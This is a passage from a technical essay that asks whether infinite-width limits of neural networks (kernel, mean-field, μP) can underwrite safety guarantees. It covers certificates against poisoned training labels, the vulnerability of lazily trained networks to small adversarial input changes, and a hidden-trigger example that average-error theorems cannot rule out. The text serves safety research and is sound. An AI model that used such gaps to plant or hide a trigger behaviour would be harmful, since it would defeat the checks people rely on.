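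Whether a certificate still holds depends on K. To be safe, a developer would count flips only until the score falls to the size of this gap, rather than to zero. In the example with five contributions, one flip leaves a score of 0.2. If the same gap applied there, the guarantee against one flip would hold at width 10,000 only if K were below about 2.2, and at width 1,000,000 only if K were below about 14. Large scores cannot offset the gap in the small-cap method, because no training score can exceed 1.

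Nobody has worked out K. Sabanayagam and colleagues explain that the literature on the NTK mostly proves rates of convergence without tracking the constants. Their more detailed version of the bound contains the factor R^(3L+1), where L is the depth and R limits how far the weights move during training. For R = 2 and L = 3 that factor is 1,024, which would make the bound useless at either width. The probability that the bound fails, over the random initial weights, also depends on the constant c. At width 10,000, that probability would be about one in 22,000 if c = 0.001 and negligible if c = 1.

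Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore describe their certificate as asymptotically exact and consider it best suited to infinitely wide networks. For finite networks they use a different method, which tracks the range of values each weight could take during training under attack. These ranges widen quickly, and on CIFAR-10 the method certified far less than the kernel method did. It was also so slow that they tried it only on linear classifiers with few parts. They end by calling for better certificates for finite networks. A developer who is content with fixed features can more easily deploy the kernel classifier itself, for which the certificate holds exactly.

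### Small changes to the input

A prediction that survives 200 corrupted labels may still change if someone alters the input slightly. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that networks in the kernel regime (also called lazy training) are vulnerable to such alterations. Their theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and fixed output weights, where each neuron's incoming weights have moved by at most order 1/√n. For an input of length 1 with d coordinates, a single step of length about 1/√d along the gradient flips the sign of the output with high probability.

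With high probability over the initial weights, at least 90% of inputs to a network trained in the kernel regime have a misclassified point within about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The cause is the random initial function. Its output is of order one, but its gradient with respect to the input has a length of about √d, so a step of length 1/√d can change the output by an order-one amount. Training in the kernel regime moves the weights too little to flatten this slope. The theorem holds for all networks in this regime at once, so no training method that stays within it avoids the problem, including training on adversarial examples, the usual defence.

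Testing with random noise would mostly miss the failures that an attacker who can follow the gradient finds near almost every input. A random step as long as the attacker's lies almost at right angles to the gradient and changes the output by only about 1/√d, or 0.04 for an image of 784 pixels.

The theorem requires the width to lie between d^2.4 and e^(d^0.24), up to unstated constant factors. If those factors were both 1, no width would qualify until d reached about three million. The experiments are better evidence for ordinary sizes. Wang and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with a test error below 1%. The smallest step that flipped a prediction shrank in proportion to 1/√d. They then trained networks of width 1,000 on adversarial examples while confining the weights to the kernel regime. Accuracy under attack fell to zero once the perturbation was slightly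 larger than 5/√d, which is 0.18 for the full images. When they let each neuron's weights move further than about 25/√n, training produced networks that withstood every attack of size 0.2. Robustness may therefore require leaving the regime in which the label certificates hold.

These findings are compatible with the certificates. Sabanayagam and colleagues state that their guarantees hold in expectation over initialisations. The initial function averages to zero over initialisations, so the average prediction can be smooth even if each network is steep. The penalty on output weights in SVM training also shrinks the initial function, whereas in the networks of Wang and colleagues the output weights never change. But a certificate against label flips does not cover altered inputs, and a bound on an output's size does not rule out a change of sign.

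### What the certificates rely on

All the certificates depend on fixed features. The count of label flips is exact because no label affects the influence of any other. If the features adapted to the labels during training, as they do in most practical models, a single flip could change the kernel and therefore every example's influence. Sorting the contributions would then no longer find the worst attack. The Layer Norm bound also needs the kernel to stay the same throughout training.

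Each certificate also covers a threat specified in advance, whether r flipped labels, a limited change to the training inputs, or a test input of any length. Each concerns a number whose meaning is already known. The sign of a score indicates a class, and an engineer can say which voltages would damage a robot arm. A language model produces text, so a bound on its numerical outputs bounds harm only if someone supplies a detector that identifies harmful text.

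## The mean-field and maximal-update limits, where features change

Unlike the kernel limit, some infinite-width limits let the features change during training. A network in one of these limits still follows equations that don't involve the width, but they are much harder to solve.

### From a list of neurons to a distribution

The mean-field network has one hidden layer and divides the sum over neurons by n, where the kernel limit divides it by √n:

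$$f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x).$$

Write θ_i = (a_i, w_i) for all the weights of neuron i, and ψ(x; θ_i) for its term a_i φ(w_i·x). Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, start by multiplying out the average squared error:

$$R=\mathbb E[y^2]+\frac2n\sum_i V(\theta_i)+\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}U(\theta_i,\theta_j),$$

$$V(\theta)=-\mathbb E[y\,\psi(x;\theta)],\qquad U(\theta,\theta')=\mathbb E[\psi(x;\theta)\,\psi(x;\theta')].$$

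V is low for a neuron whose output goes up and down with the label. U is high for two neurons that respond alike, so it penalises duplicates. Shuffling the neurons changes neither sum. The error therefore depends only on how the neurons are spread over the space of possible weights, and so does the output. Replace the list of neurons by a probability distribution ρ over θ, and the network becomes

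$$f(x)=\int\psi(x;\theta)\,\rho(d\theta).$$

A network with n neurons is the case in which ρ puts a mass of 1/n on each of n points.

Training moves these points. The gradient of R with respect to θ_i carries a factor 1/n, because one neuron makes up only an nth of the output. Multiplying the learning rate by n cancels this factor, which amounts to running ordinary gradient descent n times faster, as *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) points out. Each neuron then moves with velocity −2η∇Ψ, where

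$$\Psi(\theta;\rho)=V(\theta)+\int U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(d\theta')=\mathbb E\big[(f(x)-y)\,\psi(x;\theta)\big].$$

Ψ is the correlation between the network's current error and the output of a neuron at θ. Every neuron slides downhill on Ψ, and Ψ itself shifts as the neurons move, because f depends on all of them. The distribution therefore changes according to

$$\frac{\partial\rho_t}{\partial t}=2\eta\,\nabla_\theta\cdot\big(\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)\big).$$

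This is the mean-field evolution equation. In words, the density of neurons near any point rises by whatever flows in, less whatever flows out. Physicists use equations of the same kind for a gas of interacting particles. Mei and colleagues proved that the neurons of a network trained on fresh examples follow this equation, over any fixed length of training, as n goes to infinity and the step size goes to zero. (Their theorem requires bounded neuron outputs, which excludes ReLU, although they also tried ReLU in simulations.)

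*Statistical optimal transport* (2024) includes a proof that if ρ starts as n points, the equation exactly reproduces the training of that n-neuron network, provided the steps are infinitely small. The equation describes an infinitely wide network only when ρ starts as a smooth distribution, such as a Gaussian. The obvious way to solve it numerically is then to follow a large sample of points from that distribution, which is the same as training a wide network.

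The distribution is more useful when the data have a symmetry. Mei and colleagues studied a task in which the network had to distinguish two Gaussian clouds with the same centre but different spreads. Rotating the inputs doesn't change this task. No finite list of neurons has this rotational symmetry, but ρ keeps it if it starts with it. Only the lengths of the weight vectors then matter, so the problem in 40 dimensions reduces to an equation in one variable.

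The same method can predict when training fails. With an activation function that falls before it rises, networks of 800 neurons reached a low error from one initial scale of the weights and a high error from another, and the equation matched both outcomes. R is a convex function of ρ, so there are no bad local minima among distributions. But gradient descent cannot follow every path that lowers R, because it moves each neuron's weights continuously and cannot jump them to distant values.

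### How far one neuron moves

Suppose an input x has length 1, a ReLU neuron has w_i·x = 0.5 and a_i = 1, and the network's output is 1 below the label. We take one gradient step on the loss ½(f − y)² with η = 0.5.

With the 1/√n scaling, the neuron's input w_i·x rises by 0.5/√n. At n = 100 it goes from 0.5 to 0.55, and at n = 10,000 only to 0.505. With the mean-field scaling, it goes from 0.5 to 1.0 at either width. In all four cases the network's output moves by roughly 0.5, about halfway to the label. Each neuron contributes less to the mean-field sum, so its input has to change more to move the output by the same amount. As a result, under the mean-field scaling, the similarity of two inputs, measured by the hidden layer's activations, changes during training however wide the layer is.

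The initial outputs also differ between the two scalings. If all weights start as independent Gaussians with variance 1, the typical size of the untrained output at x is 0.71 in the kernel scaling, at any width. In the mean-field scaling it is 0.07 at n = 100 and 0.007 at n = 10,000, and it vanishes in the limit. The mean-field limit therefore removes the random initial function, which made networks in the kernel regime so easy to fool with small changes to the input. The trained function could still be steep for other reasons.

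### Scaling a deep network

In a deeper network, one wide layer feeds another through an n-by-n matrix of weights. Before training, these weights are independent of the activations they multiply, so a sum of n terms is about √n times the size of a typical term. A gradient update, however, depends on the activations it will later multiply. Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* explains that the terms then tend to share a sign, so their sum grows in proportion to n. For n = 10,000 and terms of size 1, the sum is about 10,000 instead of 100. The updates may therefore need a different scaling from the initial weights.

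Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, show that the default settings of common software don't allow stable feature learning as the width n grows. Under these settings, every weight after the first layer starts with variance 1/n and all layers share one learning rate. In a network with two hidden layers, training the middle matrix for one step moves the second layer's features by about √n times the learning rate, and the output by about n times the learning rate. The learning rate therefore has to shrink like 1/n to keep the output bounded, but then the features move by only 1/√n and the network approaches a kernel limit. A learning rate of 1/√n would let the features move by an order-one amount, but at n = 10,000 it would move the output by about 100.

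Dividing the output by a further √n solves this. The learning rate for the middle matrix can then stay constant as n grows, and the features and the output both change by order one. The first layer still changes by about 1/n, so its learning rate must be multiplied by a further factor of n. The result is the maximal-update parametrisation (μP). The table compares it with the kernel scaling, for plain stochastic gradient descent and with all multipliers absorbed into the weights.

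| Weights | Initial variance, kernel | Learning rate, kernel | Initial variance, μP | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 1 | η | 1 | ηn |
| Between hidden layers | 1/n | η/n | 1/n | η |
| Last hidden layer to output | 1/n | η/n | 1/n² | η/n |

With one hidden layer, the middle row does not apply, and μP is the mean-field scaling. Pehlevan and Bordelon (2023) derive the same result in *Lecture Notes on Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks* from three requirements. The inputs to hidden neurons must be of order one at initialisation, the predictions must change by order one in a fixed training time, and the features must also change by order one in that time. The kernel limit meets the first two requirements but not the third.

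Most engineers train transformers with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step to a standard size regardless of the gradient's size. Under Adam, n aligned weight changes add up to n times the learning rate, so the rate for hidden layers of width n must be a base value divided by n. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains that engineers can then tune the learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one. Researchers have tested this on transformers with up to 10 billion parameters. Real updates may not align as fully as μP assumes. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) cites a large 2024 evaluation that questioned this assumption and arrived at a different scaling, which performed no worse than μP.

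### Features or a fixed kernel, but not both

Yang and Hu proved that, within a broad family of scalings, no limit lets features change while the simple kernel formulas still hold. In this family, the factor that multiplies each layer's weights, the initial size of those weights, and the overall learning rate each vary as a power of the width n, and the engineer chooses the exponents.

They call a scaling stable if the hidden activations start at order one and neither they nor the output blow up with n during training. A scaling is trivial if the output never changes in the limit. For every stable, non-trivial scaling, exactly one of two things happens as n goes to infinity. Either the features of the last hidden layer change by an order-one amount for some choice of data and training time, or the output follows kernel gradient descent,

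$$f_{t+1}(x)=f_t(x)-\eta\,K(x,x_t)\,\mathcal L'\big(f_t(x_t),y_t\big),$$

with a kernel K that never changes. Here (x_t, y_t) is the training example at step t and 𝓛′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output.

The last layer's features move by about n^(−r) during training. The network learns features when r = 0, has a kernel limit when r is positive, and is unstable when r is negative. The kernel scaling in the table has r = ½. Among the feature-learning scalings, only μP lets every layer move as much as stability allows while the initial output weights keep their influence. In the others, at least some weights stay effectively frozen or lose that influence.

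The theorem covers fully connected networks whose activation function is tanh or a smooth approximation of ReLU, trained for a number of steps that does not grow with n. Some such condition on the activation function is necessary, because a linear network with one hidden layer, in which only the first layer trains, both learns features and follows a fixed kernel.

The result means that choosing different exponents will not extend the label-flipping certificates to networks that learn features. Kernel limits also have a serious defect as models of practice, because they don't capture the benefit of pretraining, which developers of language models rely on. Yang and Hu proved that in a kernel limit, a network pretrained on one task has no advantage over a randomly initialised one when it moves to a new task with a new output layer, even if the whole network is trained again.

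The dichotomy classifies rules for widening a network, not individual networks. A single network of width 4,096 belongs to one sequence of ever wider networks that approaches a kernel limit and to another that approaches a μP limit. Atanasov and colleagues illustrated this with image classifiers. They set the constants so that a network of width 64 trained identically under both scalings, then widened it under each. The wider networks did worse under the kernel scaling and better under μP. A bound on |p_n − p_∞| can therefore use whichever limit is closer to the network being studied.

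### Correlations in place of weights

With one hidden layer, the limit needs only the distribution of (a, w). Depth complicates this because the same random matrix W appears twice. The forward pass multiplies activations by W, and the backward pass, which computes the gradients, multiplies by its transpose. After one training step, the first layer's activations contain a term of the form Wᵀz, where z is the backward signal at the second layer, and the next forward pass multiplies this by W again. For a linear network, coordinate i of WWᵀz is

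$$z_i\sum_j W_{ij}^2+\text{a nearly Gaussian remainder}.$$

The n squares average 1/n each, so they sum to about 1, and a copy of z_i remains at every width. Treating W as fresh random numbers at each step would leave out this term. Yang and Hu handle such terms with a method called Tensor Programs, in which they write the entire training run as matrix multiplications and functions applied to each coordinate, then track the distribution of a typical coordinate.

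Dynamical mean-field theory, a technique from statistical physics, reaches the same limit with fewer moving parts. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, describe training without mentioning the current weights at all. Two correlation functions for each layer ℓ take their place:

$$\Phi^\ell(x,t;x',s)=\frac1n\sum_i\phi\big(h_i^\ell(x,t)\big)\,\phi\big(h_i^\ell(x',s)\big),\qquad G^\ell(x,t;x',s)=\frac1n\sum_i g_i^\ell(x,t)\,g_i^\ell(x',s).$$

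Here h_i is the sum that neuron i receives and g_i is the sensitivity of the output to that sum, rescaled to order one. Φ compares the activations for one input at time t with those for another input at time s, and G does the same for the sensitivities. Two further functions, A and B, account for the repeated use of W by measuring how the forward signals respond to small changes in the backward signals and vice versa.

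At infinite width, all these functions stop depending on the random draw of the initial weights. Together, Φ and G determine the neural tangent kernel at each moment, so the output obeys the familiar training equation with a kernel that changes over time in a predictable way. Each neuron in a layer behaves like an independent sample from

$$h^\ell(x,t)=u^\ell(x,t)+\gamma_0\int_0^t ds\sum_\alpha\big[A^{\ell-1}(x,t;x_\alpha,s)+\Delta_\alpha(s)\,\Phi^{\ell-1}(x,t;x_\alpha,s)\big]\,g^\ell(x_\alpha,s).$$

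The first term comes from the initial weights and is Gaussian, with covariance Φ from the layer below. The integral is the change from training so far. In it, Δ_α(s) is the error signal on training example α at time s, and γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning. At γ₀ = 0 only the Gaussian term remains, which is the kernel limit, while γ₀ = 1 gives the limit of Yang and Hu. The backward signals follow a matching equation that uses G and B.

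These equations are circular, since the neurons' distribution depends on the correlation functions, which are averages over that distribution. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve them by iteration:

1. Guess the correlation and response functions.
2. Draw many Gaussian samples with the covariances that the guess implies.
3. Run the equations for a single neuron on each sample.
4. Average over the samples to get new functions, and repeat until they stop changing.

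They call the derivation "not entirely rigorous", but its equations agree with those that Yang and Hu proved.

The cost is high because the functions compare every pair of examples at every pair of times. For P training examples and T time steps, the memory grows as P²T² and the computing time as P³T³. Training an actual network takes time proportional to Pn²T, so calculating the limit is cheaper only if n is much larger than PT. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and 1,000 steps, PT is 50 million, and a single correlation function would fill about ten petabytes at four bytes per entry. Bordelon and Pehlevan compared a non-linear network with the theory on ten CIFAR-10 images. (Other researchers have computed a limit on all of CIFAR-10, but for a modified form of gradient descent.)

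Approximations that need less computation work only near the kernel limit. Setting A and B to zero is accurate for small γ₀ or early in training, but inaccurate otherwise. An expansion in powers of γ₀ also fails when feature learning is strong, and it fails sooner in deeper networks.

Linear networks, with φ(z) = z, are an exception. Their correlation functions satisfy matrix equations that need no sampling, and one case has a short solution. Take one hidden layer and training inputs that are perpendicular and of equal length, suitably normalised. Let |y| be the length of the list of labels and E(t) that of the list of remaining errors. In suitable units of time,

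$$\frac{dE}{dt}=-2\,\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2\,(|y|-E)^2}\;E.$$

The square root is the component of the hidden layer's correlation function along the labels. For |y| = 1, it grows from 1 to √(1 + γ₀²), which is 1.41 for γ₀ = 1 and 3.16 for γ₀ = 3. The components in perpendicular directions stay at 1. The hidden layer therefore amplifies only the component along the labels, and the error shrinks faster as that component grows. In the kernel limit, the square root stays at 1 and the error decays as e^(−2t).

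### What the limit determines about the outputs

In a feature-learning limit, a network's output at any input after a fixed number of training steps converges to a single number. That number depends on the architecture, the data, the learning rate and the distribution of the initial weights, but not on the random draw. Outputs therefore don't vary between networks as they do in the kernel limit, and a result about the average output over networks also applies to each network.

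This would suit a safety guarantee well, because p_∞ would describe essentially every sufficiently wide network from the recipe, though the width needed can vary from input to input. But engineers sometimes train several copies of a network and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Very wide copies would all agree, even on inputs where they are all wrong. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Microsoft Research, observed that a deterministic training path rules out this use of disagreement.

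The limit is also a definite function without necessarily having a usable formula. For non-linear networks, the equations give its output at one chosen input at a time, and each output takes a lot of computation. Without a closed form or a helpful symmetry, the natural way to estimate the harm probability p_∞ is to evaluate the limit at randomly drawn inputs. The rule of three then applies as it does to the real model, and each evaluation probably takes more computation than running the network itself. Checking the first premise of the argument from width, that the limit is safe, is therefore no easier this way than checking that the model is safe.

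### Attention layers

A transformer can grow in the number of its attention heads, the size of each head, or its depth. Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, found that each choice leads to a different limit. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head computes two lists of numbers for every position in a text, a query and a key. The inner products of queries with keys set how much each position draws on each of the others. The head size is the length of each list, and the width n is the number of heads times the head size.

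If the head size m grows, stochastic gradient descent has a stable feature-learning limit only when the inner products are divided by m, whereas transformers usually divide by √m. In that limit all heads in a layer become identical, so the layer computes no more than a single head could. Bordelon and colleagues saw this begin in image-classifying transformers after 2,500 training steps, where the variance between heads fell as 1/m². If the number of heads grows while m stays fixed, the heads remain different. They become independent samples from a distribution that changes during training, much like the neurons of a mean-field network, and the model's outputs still become deterministic. Bordelon and colleagues describe this limit as "essentially uncomputable" and use the average output of the widest models they can train as a substitute.

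Depth needs its own scaling. Each layer adds its result to a running total, and for L layers a limit exists if each addition is multiplied by L^(−α), with α between ½ and 1. The weights inside the attention layers learn at infinite depth only if α = 1, but the random contributions of the initial weights then cancel out, which leaves the untrained model with less structure. With α = ½, those contributions remain but the weights inside the layers do not learn, and if the head size also goes to infinity, attention stays uniform and only averages over positions. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* calls the transfer of learning rates across depth unsettled for every α other than 1.

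Theorists can also alter the architecture to simplify the mathematics. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) fixes the matrix that produces the keys and adds a constant offset to the queries. Each attention layer is then represented by a distribution over the parameters of its heads, and training is a gradient flow on these distributions.

None of these limits closely matches practical language models. When Bordelon and colleagues trained small ones on web text with Adam, enlarging the heads helped much more when attention scores were divided by the usual √m than by the m that the stable limit requires. Their exact equations cover stochastic gradient descent, and they have only rough scaling arguments for Adam. The equations also assume that the number of training steps stays fixed as the model grows. Developers usually train larger models for longer, and Bordelon and colleagues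 warn that finite-size effects then become significant.

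## What has been proved about learning in the feature-learning limits

The first premise of the argument from width is that the limit is safe. The feature-learning limits usually have no formula, so this premise has to rest on general theorems about what training achieves. One recent theorem is about errors on the training examples, and another is about the average error on new inputs.

### Fitting the training examples

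The proof that training loss goes to zero in the kernel limit requires a fixed kernel. When the features change during training, the loss might stop falling before it reaches zero. Suppose two training inputs with labels +1 and −1 come to produce identical activations in the last hidden layer. The network then gives both the same output, say 0. The two examples' gradients for the output weights cancel, so those weights don't change even though both predictions are wrong.

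Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that this cannot happen in the μP limit of a fully connected network of any depth. The features of the training examples are linearly independent in every hidden layer at every step of training. An example's features are the activations it produces in that layer, and linear independence means that no example's list of activations is a weighted sum of the other examples' lists. "Rich" in the title means only this, so rich features need not be useful or meaningful to a person.

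Convergence then takes one more step. Gradient descent changes the output weights by

$$-\eta\sum_i \chi_i\,x_i,$$

where x_i is the list of last-layer activations for example i, and χ_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction on that example. If the weights have stopped moving, this sum is zero, and linear independence forces every χ_i to be zero. With the squared loss, every prediction then equals its label. So if training comes to rest, it does so at a global minimum of the training loss.

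The assumptions are mild. No two training inputs may be perpendicular, and no input may have inner products of equal magnitude with two others. Data from a continuous distribution satisfy both conditions with probability 1. The activation function must be smooth, which allows tanh and SiLU (a function common in open language models) but not ReLU. Earlier theorems required stronger assumptions. *A Note on the Global Convergence of Multilayer Neural Networks* covers mean-field networks of any depth only if the initial weights are correlated in a particular way. With independent initial weights, the features of deep mean-field networks collapse to zero.

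In some ways the result is weaker than its counterpart in the kernel limit. It doesn't show that the weights ever stop changing during training, and it gives no rate. With the logistic loss, a standard choice for classifiers, χ_i is never exactly zero at a finite prediction, so the weights never stop changing and the conclusion about points where they do stop doesn't apply. Features can also be linearly independent but nearly dependent, so Chen and colleagues measured how far the features were from dependence in networks with three hidden layers, trained on ten photographs of aeroplanes and cars. Under μP, the features changed a lot and stayed well separated at widths up to 4,096. The separation shrank gradually as width grew when tanh replaced SiLU.

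Like convergence in the kernel limit, the theorem concerns training loss only and holds whatever the labels are.

### What an infinitely wide network can learn

Guarantees about a model's behaviour on new inputs require a theory of generalisation. In *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) asked which targets an infinitely wide feature-learning network can learn from a feasible amount of data, and whether networks of feasible width can learn the same targets. If they can't, a theorem about the infinite-width limit might not apply to real models.

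Their learner is Bayesian and does not use gradient descent. It starts from the distribution of randomly initialised networks, called the prior. After seeing the training examples, it multiplies the probability of each network θ by

$$e^{-n\beta\,\hat L(\theta)}$$

and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here L̂ is the mean squared error on the training examples, and β sets how strongly the learner favours a good fit. The trained network is a random draw from this new distribution, the Gibbs posterior. The output is an average over n neurons, as in the mean-field limit, so the hidden features depend on the labels even at infinite width.

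To measure how hard a target y is, Vaintrob and Hänni use its reduced entropy,

$$s(y,\varepsilon)=\limsup_{n\to\infty}\;-\frac1n\log\Pr\big[L(\theta)\le\varepsilon\big],$$

where the probability is over untrained random networks and L is the mean squared error over all inputs. If s is 3, a random network of width 1,000 computes the target to within ε with a probability of roughly e^(−3,000). Such probabilities are tiny for any interesting target, so the useful quantity is the exponent per neuron, which doesn't depend on width.

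The inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1 and drawn uniformly at random, and targets take values between −1 and 1. Fix the number of layers and take a family of targets, one for each d. The theorem is that the following four statements are equivalent:

1. The infinite-width learner reaches a small average error from a number of examples that is polynomial in d.
2. A learner of polynomial width does so too.
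3. Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target to a small average error.
4. The reduced entropy is at most polynomial in d.

Theorists use "polynomial" as a stand-in for "feasible". By the counting argument for fixed kernels, a kernel method needs about 10²⁹ examples to learn products of 50 coordinates chosen from 100. A small network can compute these products, so the third statement holds, and the Bayesian learner needs only polynomially many examples at infinite width.

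### Copying neurons and sampling them

The proof rests on two constructions, one that widens a network and one that narrows it. Widening is easy to see on a small case. Suppose a hidden layer multiplies two activations by the matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Activations of (2, 1) give (4, 5). Now duplicate both neurons in each layer, and use the matrix

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}W&W\\W&W\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1&0.5&1\\1.5&-0.5&1.5&-0.5\\0.5&1&0.5&1\\1.5&-0.5&1.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

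The activations are now (2, 1, 2, 1) and the result is (4, 5, 4, 5), which is the old result repeated. The activation function acts on each number separately, so the copies stay identical in later layers and the final average over neurons doesn't change. The sum of the squared weights is still 15, because there are four times as many weights and each is half as large. With k copies of each neuron, the weights are multiplied by 1/k, and the final average and the sum of the squared weights again stay the same.

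The reduced entropy stays bounded because the sum of squares is constant. Under the prior, each hidden weight has variance 1/n, so a matrix with sum of squares 15 lowers the log probability density by 15n/2, or 7.5 per neuron at any width.

An exact copy still has probability zero, so the proof has to allow approximate copies, and many weight settings produce one. For example, because the first and third activations are equal, the first neuron of the wide layer gets the same total input if its weights change from (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) to (0.9, 1, 0.1, 1). If the narrow network has width w, each hidden neuron in the wide one needs only about w numbers to lie near prescribed values, however large n is, and the rest can be random. A target that a small network computes therefore has a small reduced entropy.

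The argument in the opposite direction starts with an infinitely wide trained network and samples some of its neurons at random. An average over 10,000 of them differs from the full average by about 1% of the size of a typical term. This sampling argument isn't enough for a deep network, because training has shaped the neurons' distribution and could have spread information thinly over a huge number of directions. Vaintrob and Hänni therefore split the directions by their eigenvalues in the layer's kernel. The eigenvalues sum to at most 1, so at most 100 of them can reach a cutoff of 0.01. The sampled neurons keep their learned values in those directions. Training has barely changed the distribution in the others, so fresh random numbers from the prior can replace the learned values there. The resulting error is proportional to the square root of the cutoff, so lowering the cutoff makes it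 as small as required. This gives a network of polynomial width that agrees with the infinitely wide one at every input.

Generalisation follows because small networks have few parameters, so polynomially many examples are enough to bring the training error close to the true error for all such networks at once. The copying argument also shows that accurate networks have a prior probability of at least e^(−nK) for some polynomial K. The posterior's expected training error therefore exceeds theirs by at most K/β, which is negligible when β is large.

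### How much the assumptions matter

The Bayesian learner is the largest departure from practice. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that ordinary training finds the Gibbs posterior, and on some targets it clearly doesn't. For example, a small network can compute the product of all d coordinates, so the Bayesian learner can learn it from polynomially many examples, but standard gradient training fails to learn it even for moderate d. The theorem bounds the number of examples needed but not the computing time.

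Depth is also a problem because the exponents in the polynomials grow in proportion to the number of layers. Even if the required width were only d^L for L layers, an input of 100 coordinates would need a million neurons per layer at L = 3 and 10²⁰⁰ at L = 100. The paper does not specify the true exponents or claim that its constants are practical.

The other two assumptions look less serious. Requiring a bounded activation function excludes ReLU, but capping ReLU at a high value has little effect. Assuming Boolean inputs mostly keeps the proof simple. Their uniform distribution matters more for safety, because the theorem averages errors over random strings of +1 and −1, which are nothing like real prompts.

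Vaintrob and Hänni have reasons to expect better bounds. The current bounds depend on depth because each layer can magnify the errors of the layer before. They are working on an extension to networks that correct small disturbances in their activations, which experimenters have observed in trained models. Errors would not build up in the same way in these networks, so they believe the exponents would no longer depend on depth. Much of the mean-field analysis also applies to stochastic gradient descent, so a version for ordinary training may be possible. They are less hopeful about networks that aren't very wide, because a computation there may run through a single neuron with no duplicates, and a random sample of neurons would probably miss it.

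### Predicting the benefit of pretraining

The learnability theorem separates feasible from infeasible learning but gives no numbers. For simpler networks, a feature-learning limit does give numbers, even for the benefit of pretraining, which kernel limits cannot capture. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) calculates this benefit when features change.

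Their simplest case is a linear network with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs in D dimensions. The network first trains on unlimited data from a source task, whose labels depend on one direction in the input space. As in the linear network of the previous section, training stretches the features along that direction only, and the kernel there grows from 1 to 1 + χ = √(1 + γ²), where γ is the strength of feature learning. The features are then frozen, and the output weights train on νD examples of a target task, with ν below 1. If the correlation between the two tasks' directions is α, the test loss on the target task simplifies to

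$$(1-\nu)\left[1-\alpha^2+\frac{\alpha^2}{(1+\chi\nu)^2}\right].$$

Without pretraining, the loss is 1 − ν. For γ = 3 and ν = ½, pretraining on an identical task reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.12. Pretraining reduces it only to 0.40 when the tasks have a correlation of ½, and leaves it at 0.5 when they are unrelated.

Pretraining can also lead to a higher loss than training from scratch. This can happen when source data are limited, because the features stretch partly along a random direction that reflects noise in the sample. Extremely strong feature learning is risky even with plenty of data, because the features collapse onto the source direction. The loss is then 1 − α², no matter how many target examples the network trains on. For α = ½ the loss is 0.75, whereas a network trained from scratch with ν = 0.9 reaches 0.1.

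Non-linear networks have no such formula, but Lauditi and colleagues solved the limiting equations numerically and compared the results with ReLU networks of width 20,000. The networks trained on 10,000 images to distinguish one pair of CIFAR-10 classes, then on 200 images to distinguish a different pair. The theory closely predicted the test loss during the second stage, and pretraining lowered that loss at every strength of feature learning tested. Pretraining gave no benefit when the source task was a fifth-degree polynomial and the target was quadratic, although the two depended on similar directions.

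This is useful evidence for the third premise, that the limit covers the training procedure, because developers of language models also train in stages. But the closed formulas apply only to linear networks whose inputs have no preferred direction. Like the learnability theorem, they predict the average loss, and a low average is not enough for a safety guarantee.

### From low average error to safe behaviour

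Suppose the target is harmless and equals 0 everywhere, and the detector flags any output above ½. The squared error is more than ¼ wherever the detector fires, so a mean squared error of ε limits the harm rate to 4ε. For ε = 0.01 that limit is 4%, which 75 tests without a failure would also establish. A harm rate of one in a billion requires ε = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The number of training examples in Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem is polynomial in the reciprocal of the permitted error. If it grew only in direct proportion to that reciprocal, the theorem would require about four billion examples, more than the three billion tests without a failure that would give the same bound.

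The theorem guarantees nothing about a model's behavior on rare triggers. For example, when d = 100, a small network can compute either the harmless target or one that equals 1 when the first 50 coordinates are all +1, and 0 otherwise. These two targets differ on a fraction 2⁻⁵⁰ of inputs, or about one in 10¹⁵, so even 10¹² random training examples have only a 0.1% chance of including the trigger. In the other 99.9% of cases, both targets produce the same training data and therefore the same trained model. By the theorem's criterion, that model succeeds on both targets, although it must be wrong about the trigger on one of them.

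The narrow network agrees with the infinitely wide one at every input, but this does not show that either matches the target. If the infinitely wide network misbehaves on the trigger, the narrow one does too.

Harmful targets are as learnable as safe ones. Let +1 stand for a safe action and −1 for a harmful one. Reversing the sign of every output weight turns a network that computes f into one that computes −f, and the prior gives both the same probability. So a target y and its reverse −y, which takes the harmful action wherever y takes the safe one, have exactly the same reduced entropy and are equally easy to learn. Whether the limit is safe therefore depends first on the labels, which someone has to check separately. A language model's pretraining target is human text, some of it harmful, and a model that learned this target accurately would produce harmful text as well.

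## Corrections for finite width

Suppose a developer has shown that the limit is safe. The argument from width then needs its second premise, that the real network is close to the limit. The certificates against label flips relied on a bound of this kind, with constants that nobody has worked out. Theorists also try to calculate the gap itself, usually as a series

$$q_n=q_\infty+\frac{c_1}{n}+\frac{c_2}{n^2}+\cdots,$$

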